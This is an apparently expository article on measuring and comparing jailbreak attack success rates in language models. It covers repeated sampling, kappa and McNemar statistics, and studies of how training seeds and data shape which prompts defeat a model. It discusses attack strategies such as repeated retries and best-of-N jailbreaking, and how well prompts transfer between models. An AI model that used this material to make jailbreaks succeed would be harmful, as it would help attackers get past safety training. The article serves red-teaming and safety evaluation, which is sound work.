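Most benchmarks collect only one response per prompt, which makes sense if the goal is to measure the overall attack success rate. For a fixed number of responses, using more prompts gives a more precise estimate. For example, 4,000 responses from model A give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points if each answers a different prompt, but 1.6 points if they consist of 20 responses to each of 200 prompts. However, without repeated responses to the same prompt, a tester can't separate lasting differences between models from chance.

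### When equal rates separate

Attackers can usually try again, and repeated attempts can separate models whose one-attempt rates are equal. If a prompt counts as a success when any of ten attempts works, model G's rate rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Model H's rate stays at 30%, because attacks on it always work on 30% of prompts and never on the rest. If a prompt counts only when every attempt works, model H has the higher rate.

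| Failure profile | Self-kappa | One attempt | Any of 3 attempts | Any of 10 attempts | All of 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every prompt (G) | 0 | 30% | 66% | 97% | 3% |
| 40% on three-quarters of prompts, 0% on the rest | 0.14 | 30% | 59% | 75% | 5% |
| 100% on 30% of prompts, 0% on the rest (H) | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Which model is safer depends on the attacker. With unlimited attempts, an attacker will get G to comply with almost all requests, but H will never comply with 70% of them. An attacker who has only one attempt, perhaps because the provider closes accounts after a suspicious request, has the same chance of success with either model.

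Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, applied the "any" rule to three responses per request. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to several GPT models, with and without the software that turns a model into a research assistant. With one such assistant, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 2% to 20%, or from one request to ten. The average one-attempt rate could then be anywhere from 6.7%, if each of those ten requests worked once in three attempts, to 20%, if they worked every time. Readers need both rates to judge how consistently the model fails, and the paper gives the average one-attempt rates in an appendix.

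Chouldechova and colleagues found that a model's failure profile changed while its average stayed nearly the same. They sent 100 harmful requests to chat versions of Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. They then added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the one-attempt success rate stayed close to 0.2 under almost all settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures.

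As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts went up. A request whose success probability falls from 90% to 70% is still almost certain to succeed at least once in 49 attempts, while one that rises from 0% to 3% now has a 78% chance of doing so.

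A developer could therefore raise a model's temperature, measure the same one-attempt attack success rate as before, and miss that attackers who try repeatedly can now get answers to more requests. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, however, that rate rose more clearly with temperature, so an ordinary test would have given some warning.

Larsen's data suggest that retrying a prompt often works if the prompt has any chance of working. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. For half of these combinations, the expected number of attempts needed was two or fewer. Prompts that work less than about one time in 20 will often be missing from this group, so the figure applies to the easier targets.

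Gains and losses on individual prompts also cancel out in tests unrelated to safety. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of meaningless made-up words before exam questions and measured how often models still answered correctly. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one benchmark did not change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the 10% of questions where the added text did the most harm, its accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 percentage points.

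The worst tenth of questions will always show some apparent harm, even if the added text has no effect, because some questions do badly by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance harm by repeatedly sampling the responses collected without the added text, treating some of them as if they had been collected with it, and calculating the same measure. They subtracted this estimate to get the 19.7 points. They also checked whether the added text had the most effect on questions that a model answered inconsistently. The link looked strong when they measured both from the same responses, but the correlation was only 0.21 when they used separate responses for each.

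A tester comparing A and B can use both precautions. To estimate how many disputed prompts chance alone would produce, the tester can split A's repeated responses into two groups and compare the groups as if they came from two models. If the tester picks out the prompts on which A seems much worse than B, collecting new responses to those prompts will show how much of the gap was due to chance.

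## Counting the prompts on which two models disagree

A tester can compare two models after learning how consistent each one is. In the 200-prompt example, models A and B have equal attack success rates of 30%. Both failed on 24 prompts, each failed alone on another 36, and neither failed on 104. Several statistics summarize these four counts in one number, and each measures something different.

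### Four statistics from one table

The disagreement rate is 72/200, or 36%. Whether that is high depends on the rate expected by chance. Two models with attack success rates of 30% and independent failures would disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of prompts.

Cohen's kappa builds that comparison in. A and B agree on 64% of prompts, and chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, so

*κ* = (0.64 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.14

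*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa, for models with equal rates, as the share of prompts on which one model copies the other's result. Here, B would copy A's result on that share and draw its own at random on the rest, with a 30% chance of failure. Copying on 14% of prompts would produce the 24 shared failures.

The overlap of failures is the number of prompts on which both models fail, divided by the number on which at least one does. Here it is 24/96, or 25%. If the models failed independently, it would be about 18%. This measure ignores prompts on which neither model fails. If a tester added 800 easy prompts that both models answered safely, the disagreement rate would fall from 36% to 7% and kappa would rise from 0.14 to 0.36, but the overlap would still be 25%.

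With several responses per prompt, the tester can correlate the two models' failure rates across prompts. With one response per prompt and equal overall rates, this correlation equals kappa, 0.14. Repeated responses let the tester remove the noise, but the correlation does not measure differences in how widely each model's failure rates vary. If A fails 10% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the others, while B fails 20% and 40% of the time on the same halves, the true correlation is 1 even though the models differ by 10 points on every prompt.

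| Statistic | A and B | Unrelated failures | Possible range at 30% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 36% | 42% | 0% to 60% | How often does the choice of model matter? |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0 | −0.43 to 1 | How far does agreement exceed chance? |
| Overlap of failures | 25% | 18% | 0% to 100% | When either model fails, how often do both? |
| Correlation (one response) | 0.14 | 0 | −0.43 to 1 | Are the same prompts risky for both? |

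Repeated responses also allow a stricter count of disagreements. Chang and colleagues count a prompt only if exactly one of two models fails on it at least nine times in ten. This rule can still count a small difference as a disagreement, such as when one model fails 91% of the time and the other 89%. The disagreements between their most closely related models were small differences of this kind, not reversals.

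### Error consistency, from images to language models

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced kappa, which they called error consistency, as a way to compare the mistakes of machine-learning systems. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people recognise objects in the same way. Accuracy can't show this, because two systems can be right equally often for different reasons. They gave networks and people the same images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, scored each answer as right or wrong, and calculated kappa for every pair. The networks' mistakes resembled one another more than people's did. Kappa between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments.

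They took a kappa of zero to mean that two systems use independent strategies. This is reasonable for an image network, which normally gives the same picture the same label each time, but a language model that samples its answers can have a kappa near zero with an exact copy of itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version also accounts for which wrong option a model chooses and the probability it gives each option. It reduces to error consistency when results have only two outcomes. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions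 that both got wrong.

These results concern knowledge and may not carry over to refusals, which developers shape through their own safety training. For jailbreaks, *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports an average kappa among four models of 0.25 on one set of harmful requests and 0.53 on another. The second set had more requests that no model answered (36.2% against 4.6%), and shared safe responses can raise kappa just as the 800 easy prompts did. Kappa therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as on the two models being compared.

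### Comparing with each model's own disagreement

The kappa of 0.14 between A and B could mean that they have the same failure profile or that they have very little in common. It depends on each model's kappa with itself. On a prompt where their failure probabilities are *p*_A and *p*_B, the chance that they give different results is

*p*_A(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_A)

The average of the two models' self-disagreement on that prompt is

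*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (*p*_A − *p*_B)². Averaged over all prompts, this gives

disagreement between models − average self-disagreement = average of (*p*_A − *p*_B)²

So the extra disagreement measures how much the two failure profiles differ. Ignoring sampling noise, it is zero only if they are identical. The table shows what the observed 36% would mean if A and B were equally consistent. The typical gap is the square root of the extra disagreement.

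| Self-kappa of each model | Self-disagreement | Typical gap in failure probability | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 36% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 29% | 26 points | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 21% | 39 points | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 60 points | 0.14 |

The tester has to rerun both models. Suppose model G fails 30% of the time on every prompt, while model H always fails on the same 30% of prompts and never on the rest. Two runs of G disagree on 42% of prompts, and so do a run of G and a run of H, so someone who reran only G would conclude that the two models were the same. Two runs of H never disagree, so the average self-disagreement is 21%, and the typical gap between the models' failure rates on a prompt is 46 points.

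Setting the temperature to 0 can eliminate a model's disagreement with itself without making the results more robust. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested quantized copies of three small chat models, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a phone or laptop. At temperature 0, the original models reproduced 100 replies exactly. Copies stored at 8 bits per weight predicted text almost as well as the originals, but their verdicts differed from the originals' on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, with no clear change in the overall rate.

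A lightly altered copy may therefore be a better baseline than an exact rerun when the temperature is 0. Kaya's test probably produced more changes than an ordinary test would, because it started each reply with the first words of a compliant answer. This left many replies close to the line between complying and refusing.

### Rare failures and unequal rates

Kappa is unstable when failures are rare. If two models each fail on four of 200 prompts, they agree on at least 96% of the prompts, but kappa is −0.02 if they share no failures, 0.23 if they share one, 0.49 if they share two and 1 if they share all four. One mistaken verdict can therefore change kappa by about 0.25. If both models fail on 30% of the prompts, one more shared failure raises kappa by only 0.02.

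Medical researchers know this problem well. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same verdict on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Almost all the shared verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. In a rebalanced version of the data, about half of the shared verdicts were "no", and the same 88% agreement gave a kappa of 0.77.

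One common remedy, prevalence-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of the models' failure rates. It therefore equals 1 minus twice the disagreement rate and adds no information to that rate. For two models that each fail on 2% of prompts, it would be at least 0.92 even if they had no failures in common. Reporting the four counts themselves is clearer.

Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping an interval for every kappa. The tester draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's two results together, and recalculates kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. When Klein and colleagues simulated pairs with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and wider when the rate was near 0% or 100%. For A and B, a standard large-sample formula gives roughly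 0 to 0.29, so 200 prompts are barely enough to show that their failures overlap more than chance would predict.

Unequal attack success rates cause a different problem by capping kappa. If one model fails on 5% of prompts and another on 40%, kappa can't exceed 0.15, even if the second model fails on every prompt the first fails on. Equal rates remove this cap, so kappa is easiest to interpret when the rates are equal.

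### How disagreement widens the margin of error

A and B have the same rate on these 200 prompts, but a buyer wants to know whether their rates would also match on other prompts of the same kind. When two models have equal measured rates on the same *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(number of disputed prompts) / *n*

For A and B, the standard error is √72 / 200, or 4.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±8.3 points. If they had disagreed on only 12 prompts, the standard error would have been √12 / 200, or 1.7 points, and the margin ±3.4. The measured difference is zero in both cases, but with fewer disagreements it is much stronger evidence that the overall rates are similar.

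Prompts on which both models fail, or neither does, cancel out of the difference between their attack success rates. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many prompts as one that gave each model its own separate sample. A and B have so few failures in common that pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by only 14%. To measure the difference in their rates to within ±3 points, a tester would need about 1,540 prompts, compared with about 260 if the models disagreed on only 6% of prompts.

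Even these figures are optimistic if the prompts come in groups, such as the same request used in ten attacks, because results within a group tend to be similar. Kotawala found that four of nine neighbouring pairs on another leaderboard were too close to separate reliably. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number to six.

McNemar's test is the standard check for a difference between two rates measured on the same prompts. It ignores the prompts on which the models agree and asks whether the disputed ones split evenly. If *b* is the number on which only A fails and *c* the number on which only B fails, the test statistic is

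(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

For A and B, the statistic is (36 − 36)² / 72 = 0, the lowest value possible. It would also be zero if the disputed prompts had split 6 to 6 or 60 to 60. McNemar's test can't detect disagreement that splits evenly, because it tests whether the rates are equal, not whether the models fail on the same prompts. With 72 disputed prompts, the split would have to be at least 45 to 27 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

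Kaya's results include a real case of balanced disagreement. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B and the original received different verdicts on 104 of 562 harmful requests (18.5%). Each version alone complied on 52 of these, so their attack success rates were equal. On a separate set of 400 jailbreak prompts, without prefilled replies, the same two versions disagreed on 67. The original alone complied on 54 and the copy alone on 13. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million tests.

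A result that is not significant doesn't prove the rates are equal either. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes two methods, tested on video understanding, that disagreed on 35 of 200 questions and split them 18 to 17. With that many disagreements, the true difference would have to be 8.3 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For A and B, it would have to be 11.9 points.

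To support a claim of equal rates, a tester can choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter and check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin in either direction. Kaya chose 5 points. The interval for the Llama copy in the first test ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points, so by this standard its rate was equivalent to the original's, even though the two models disagreed on 104 requests. The interval for A and B is about ±7 points, which is too wide to pass. If they had disagreed on 12 prompts, the interval would have been ±2.8 points and they would have passed.

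### Two small models at 72.4%

Failure-First's *VLA Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Analysis* appears to show two models failing equally often but in different scenarios. Failure-First, a project that tests AI systems meant to control robots, gave 31 text descriptions of attacks to two small language models, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and Qwen3 1.7B. Both had an attack success rate of 72.4%, but they received identical verdicts in only 10 of the 31 scenarios, or 32%.

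This figure would be almost impossible if "identical" meant that both models failed or both were safe. Each model had valid verdicts for 29 scenarios, of which it failed in 21 and was safe in 8. If those were the same 29 scenarios, the models could disagree on at most 16 and would agree on at least 13, or 45%. Counting the five verdicts that the judges could not complete as mismatches could lower the minimum agreement to 10 of 31, but only if the models were never both safe in the same scenario.

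More likely, the comparison used finer categories than the attack success rate does. The verdicts distinguish full from partial compliance, while the attack success rate counts both as failures. If one model complied fully and the other partly, the scenario would count as a disagreement even though both failed. Given each model's mix of verdicts, unrelated results would match about 36% of the time, so a 32% match rate is close to chance.

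Failure-First later reported an exact agreement of 43.8% and a kappa of −0.007 for the same two models on scenarios of this type. Unreliable judges could produce a kappa near zero whatever the models did. For four of the seven types of attack, the two models graded each other, so a different judge scored each model. When people audited Qwen3's verdicts, it was right 15% of the time, and it gave the "partial" verdict in 58% of cases. Failure-First's *The Evaluation Crisis in Embodied AI Safety* reports that the DeepSeek judge labelled 12 of 39 harmless exchanges as full or partial compliance. Failure-First treats the success rates from this method as upper limits.

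The sample is also small. With 21 failures in 29 scenarios, each model's true rate could be from about 54% to 85%, before allowing for judge error. These results don't establish that the two models have equal rates, or that they fail in different scenarios.

### Forty-one matched pairs

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, which gave 8,911 pairs. A 40-item test of overall level (called ability in item response theory) separated 99.5% of the pairs on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it could not separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company and 17 were from different companies. These pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 of the 5,067 items, or about 21%.

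Many of these disagreements do not involve attacks. The collection includes 1,318 harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much and 817 questions that test whether it tells the truth, which together make up 42% of the items. Two models could in principle have 1,052 disagreements without differing on any harmful request.

Noise could also account for a large part of the total. A model typically disagreed with itself on 25% of the truthfulness questions and 2.8% of one set of 802 harmful requests, or about 230 items in total. Noise would explain about 320 of the 1,052 disagreements if the other six benchmarks were as stable as those harmful requests, and all 1,052 if they were as unstable as the truthfulness questions. The hosted model that appeared under two names provides a middle estimate, since it disagreed with itself on about 10% of items. At that rate, noise would account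 for roughly half of the median, and the typical gap in failure probability would be about 33 points.

A second experiment gives better evidence that much of the disagreement lasts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 hosted models on 500 selected items and matched each model's new responses to the earlier set they agreed with most. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The matching would have been less reliable if disagreements between models were only noise. However, differences in the models' overall scores may have made matching easier, so the success rate could be lower among models with equal scores.

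### Reading the disputed responses

People can read the responses to find out how many disagreements come from the judge's mistakes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes such a check on two models with similar performance. The researchers looked only at prompts on which the judge had scored the models differently, because they expected these to include more borderline answers. They agreed with the judge on 91% of 80 responses to dangerous requests. If the judge's mistakes were independent, correcting the labels would remove about 16% of the disagreements, because the two labels for a prompt match when exactly one of them is changed.

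In Kaya's study, the judge gave different verdicts to the 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 3B and the original on 101 requests. Kaya, the only human labeller, read both replies to each request without knowing which version had written them, and found that only 43 pairs really differed. Most replies had been cut off at 128 tokens, often just as the model was starting to comply, which made them hard for the judge to classify.

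Reading only the disputed responses would miss prompts on which the judge wrongly gave both models the same verdict. Kaya also read 25 random pairs that the judge had scored as harmful for both versions and 25 scored as safe for both, then weighted the results to represent all the requests. A tester comparing A and B could do the same with samples from the 24 prompts on which both failed and the 104 on which neither failed.

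### Failures shared by seven models

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent 6,000 prompts, 3,178 of them labelled malicious, to seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts. Of those 509 prompts, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model and 18 (3.5%) from all seven.

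The 3.5% figure overstates how different the models are, because their attack success rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.2%. The safest model failed on only about 90 prompts, so at most about 90 could have succeeded against all seven. The table compares the observed counts with two extremes. In the first, the models fail independently, and only on malicious prompts. In the second, each model fails on every prompt that succeeds against a safer one.

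| Prompts that defeat | Independent failures | Observed | Fully nested failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model | about 1,250 | 509 | about 370 |
| Exactly one model | about 1,010 | 159 | about 50 |
| All seven models | 0 | 18 | about 90 |

The first two counts are much closer to the nested extreme than to the independent one. The models fail on many of the same prompts, partly because some malicious prompts are much harder to refuse than others.

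The 159 failures by a single model are also the ones most likely to be mistakes by the judge. Each is one harmful verdict among seven, and the judge could produce all of them by mislabeling only 0.4% of the safe responses. In a hand-checked sample with an unusually high share of harmful responses, the judge flagged as harmful 2.8% of the responses that the first annotator considered safe. Some of the 159 are probably also chance failures, because each model gave only one response per prompt.

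Neither problem explains the pattern within model families as easily. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful responses and no Llama or Qwen model did. Independent mistakes would rarely produce this split, though a judge that misclassified answers in Gemma's style might. Mishra and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data and training methods that models in a family share.

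## How much disagreement comes from separate training runs

In a test of 150 small models, Chang and colleagues found that training a model a second time in the same way produced a model that failed on noticeably different prompts, almost as different as if the data had changed too. If models in a family share failures because they share data and training methods, the second model should have failed on nearly the same prompts as the first.

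### The 150 models

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In both stages, the software makes random choices based on a starting number called a seed. In this experiment, the pretraining seed determined the model's initial weights and the order of the training text. The post-training seed determined only the order of the training examples.

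The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 models twice, using the same examples in a different order each time. About one in eight examples in the first stage of post-training came from safety datasets.

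Every model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, or about 9.6 million responses in all. Of the prompts, 2,000 came from a dataset called WildJailbreak. The other 1,212 came from the HarmBench benchmark and combined 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are fixed wordings that can go around any request. A trained classifier, WildGuard, judged the responses, and any coherent response that was not a refusal counted as a failure. (Some of these responses are harmless, but the main results were similar when only harmful answers counted.)

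### Sharing a run, the data or neither

Chang and colleagues compared the failure profiles of every pair of models and corrected the correlations for sampling noise. They call two models with the same base model twins, because both inherit everything from one pretraining run. The table also shows what each correlation would imply for two models with equal attack success rates, assuming the average failure rate and spread of failure probabilities in the study's main recipe.

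| What the models share | Pairs | Corrected correlation | Typical gap in failure probability | Disagreement with one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run (twins) | 75 | 0.984 | 6 points | 27% |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 300 | 0.811 | 21 points | 31% |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 23 points | 32% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The averages followed this order in all 25 recipes. The least similar twins, at 0.966, were closer than the most similar models from separate runs on the same data, at 0.857. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

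An ordinary benchmark, with one answer per prompt, could easily miss the effect of separate training runs. If one of these models were tested twice this way, its results would differ on about 27% of prompts. Results from two models trained in separate runs would differ on about 31%, so sampling noise would account for most of the disagreement.

The study did not select pairs of models with equal attack success rates, but some pairs had nearly equal rates. For the main recipe, Chang and colleagues made twelve models from three pretraining runs, with rates between 46.3% and 51.2%. One model from the first run failed 51.2% of the time, and two twins from the third run failed 51.0% and 50.8% of the time. Every pair of twins from the third run had a correlation of at least 0.976, while pairs with one model from the first run and one from the third had correlations between 0.803 and 0.826. A buyer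 could not tell from the three rates alone which two models fail on the same prompts.

A correlation near 0.8 still means that separate runs have much in common, and outright reversals between them are rare. For a typical pair of models trained on the same data, only about seven of the 3,211 prompts make one model fail at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another run failed about 7% less often than the first. An attacker's good collection of prompts for one model would therefore work nearly as well on the other.

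Individual prompts transfer less reliably. When a prompt made one model fail at least nine times in ten, it did the same to that model's twin 75.0% of the time, to a model from another training run on the same data 60.9% of the time, and to a model trained on different data 58.7% of the time. Some of the prompts that didn't transfer between twins were close to the threshold and missed it because of sampling noise.

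The small effect of data may partly reflect the choice of recipes. All 25 derive from five groups of mostly web text, and many are filtered versions or mixtures of one another. One recipe kept only the top 3% of documents by an educational-quality score, and its models had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models from other recipes. Models from different developers may have even less in common. The 150 models had an average correlation of 0.636 with OLMo 2 1B, a separately pretrained model of about the same size that went through nearly the same post-training.

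### How often a model fails

Data affects a model's overall attack success rate more than it affects which prompts the model fails. After correcting the rates for the judge's errors, Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance between models to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed.

These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and the ranking of the factors depends on which classifier judges the responses. With a different judge, Qwen3Guard, the data recipe explained 23% of the variance and the base model 49%. Under either judge, repeating the pretraining on the same data typically changed a model's rate by two to three percentage points.

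Twins can have different attack success rates even though they fail on nearly the same prompts. The four models from the main recipe's first run had rates between 46.9% and 51.2%. Such a shift does not affect the correlation. Two models from separate runs with equal rates may therefore share fewer of the prompts they fail on than two twins whose rates differ by four points.

### Prompts that are hard for every model

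Separate runs agree partly because some requests are harder to refuse than others, whatever the model. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found this in models from several companies in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack tries random variations of a request until one works, so they ranked the requests for each model by the number of attempts needed. The rank correlation was 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models. It was 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with a defence called circuit breaking, so a different kind of protection can change which requests are hard to jailbreak. The models differed far more in the number of attempts each request took than in how they ranked the requests.

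To remove this shared difficulty, Chang and colleagues estimated, for each model, how strong each of the 91 HarmBench templates was and how hard each of the 300 requests was to refuse. They then subtracted both effects from the failure rates. The remainder reflects particular combinations of template and request, such as a role-play that works unusually well for fraud but not for weapons.

Removing the shared difficulty lowered the correlation between separate runs on the same data from 0.772 to 0.421, but lowered the correlation between twins only from 0.982 to 0.946. Separate runs therefore agree fairly well on which templates and requests are dangerous, but much less on which combinations of the two are.

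Hughes and colleagues looked only at the difficulty of requests, so their results fit with these. A tester can learn something about which subjects a model handles badly from tests of other models, but has to try a particular jailbreak on the model itself to know whether it works.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Two runs with different seeds start from different weights and see the text in a different order. To find out whether either of these causes the models to fail on different prompts, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the main recipe's models twice more from its original seed. They checked that the initial weights matched exactly. Each run took about four days on eight graphics processors.

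The copies still diverged because graphics processors do not always carry out a calculation in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. In a short test, the weights of two such runs differed by a few parts per million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of full pretraining, the distance between the first copy's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's weights and those of a model with a different seed.

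After post-training, models from runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for twins. Chang and colleagues also trained two models, each with the initial weights of one existing run and the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

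A developer who wants to preserve a model's failure profile must therefore keep the trained weights, because the data, code and seed are not enough to recreate it. If a developer loses or retires a base model and retrains it with identical settings, an auditor's old jailbreak results describe the new model only about as well as they describe any other run on that data.

Some of the difference between runs comes from how strongly each prompt triggers refusal inside the model. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones, and measure how far each prompt moves the activity along it. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues replaced this value with one based on the value in a model from another run. The edit made the two models' failure profiles more alike, closing about half of the gap between the similarity expected of separate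 runs and that of twins. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the profiles became less alike. The experiment covered twelve combinations of models from one recipe. In three of them, they also tried the edit at an earlier layer, where it made the profiles more alike in some combinations and less alike in others, with an average effect close to zero.

Researchers had found that training randomness changes individual answers, but they had not shown this in models trained to refuse. Chang and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which models that differed only in their seed reached nearly equal accuracy but disagreed on individual predictions. In those studies of BERT, an early language model, a new fine-tuning seed added more disagreement than a new pretraining seed, the opposite of the jailbreak result. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds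 a new output layer with random weights, while the post-training seed in the jailbreak experiment changed only the order of the examples.

### Other safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same 110,800 safety examples. Chang and colleagues replaced all of them with examples from other public datasets and post-trained the main recipe's three base models again. Among the new models, twins were again closer than models from separate runs. The difference was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same runs with the original safety data.

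However, changing the safety data had a larger effect than changing the run. Pairs of models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had an average correlation of 0.558. Chang and colleagues had predicted that it would be above 0.811, the average for separate runs with the same safety data. They therefore limit their main claim to models with the same post-training.

Almost all of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the HarmBench prompts. The original safety data included about 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set, so replacing them probably changed how the models handled that style of attack in particular. The models' overall failure rate also fell from 49% to 25%, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

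Companies that build competing models rarely share a base model, pretraining data or safety data. If models A and B come from two such companies, a correlation of 0.8 between their failure profiles would be surprisingly high.

### Model size and judge errors

The trends in this study are not a sound basis for predicting how much a new training run matters in commercial models, which can be hundreds of times larger. Twins were closer than models from separate runs by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. But when only harmful answers counted as failures, the gap grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 to 0.165. Testing even moderately larger models would take a lot of processor time. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours.

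The judge, WildGuard, is a more immediate concern. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. WildGuard caught nearly every real failure, but almost half of the responses it flagged as failures were refusals or incoherent.

Errors like these matter less for the correlations than for the rates. If the judge overstated every failure probability by the same factor, the correlations would not change. When Chang and colleagues corrected the two sources of prompts separately, the gap between twins and separate runs moved only from 0.173 to 0.168. This correction would not remove errors that depend on a response's wording. Twins write very similar responses, so a judge could misjudge both in the same way and make them seem more alike than they are.

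To test whether the effect came from the judge, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. By their labels, the average correlation was 0.635 between twins and 0.479 between models from separate runs. Both figures are low because they rest on three responses per prompt and have no noise correction. The gap of 0.156 has a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect does not come entirely from the judge.

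The human check doesn't settle how large the effect is. The judge's labels gave a gap of 0.203 on the same responses, and the interval for the difference between the judge's gap and the human one is wide enough that the judge's figure could be twice the true one. The two authors who labelled the responses also often disagreed. When they settled their disagreements, the final label matched the first choice of the author who had registered the study's predictions about twice as often as it matched the other author's. Each author's own labels still gave a positive gap (0.144 and 0.124).

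### What an evaluator can learn from one run

Testers often report which attack works best against a model. Among the 91 templates, the best one for a model was also the best for its twin in 67% of pairs, but for a model from a separate run on the same data in only 27%. Sampling noise and the post-training seed explain why the best template differs between twins, so most of the differences between separate runs come from the new training run.

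The ranking of any two templates is more stable, but a clear lead can still reverse. If one template succeeds 60% of the time against the tested model and another succeeds 45% of the time, the first leads by 15 points. Chang and colleagues grouped the leads by size after seeing the results and found that leads of 10 to 20 points reversed in 2.2% of comparisons between twins and 25.3% of comparisons between separate runs on the same data. Leads of more than 20 points reversed in 0.05% and 8.9% of these comparisons, respectively.

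The results for twins show why a tester could be overconfident. A tester who repeated the test on the same model, or even post-trained it again, would confirm almost every lead of 15 points, but about a quarter of such leads would reverse on a new pretraining run.

Overall rates have the same problem when a developer compares two datasets to see which produces safer models. If the developer trains one model on each, the comparison ranks them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe. The error rate is 14.8% for recipes whose averages differ by at least two points.

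The remedy is to train more base models. The table gives the standard error of a recipe's average failure rate, as WildGuard measures it.

| Base models | Post-training seeds for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 points |

By the same formula, a standard error of one point would take 12 base models. Pretraining a model in this study took about 25 times as much computing as post-training it, so a developer could post-train one base model many times with the computing needed to pretrain another, but could not learn from those runs how unusual that base model is.

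A buyer, by contrast, chooses between finished models, not datasets. If A consistently fails on 36 prompts that B handles safely, it doesn't matter to the buyer whether the cause was the data or random variation in training. The cause matters when the developer replaces A. A new version built on the same base model with the same safety data will probably keep most of A's weak points. A version with a new base model needs a full set of new tests, even if the developer reports no change in method.

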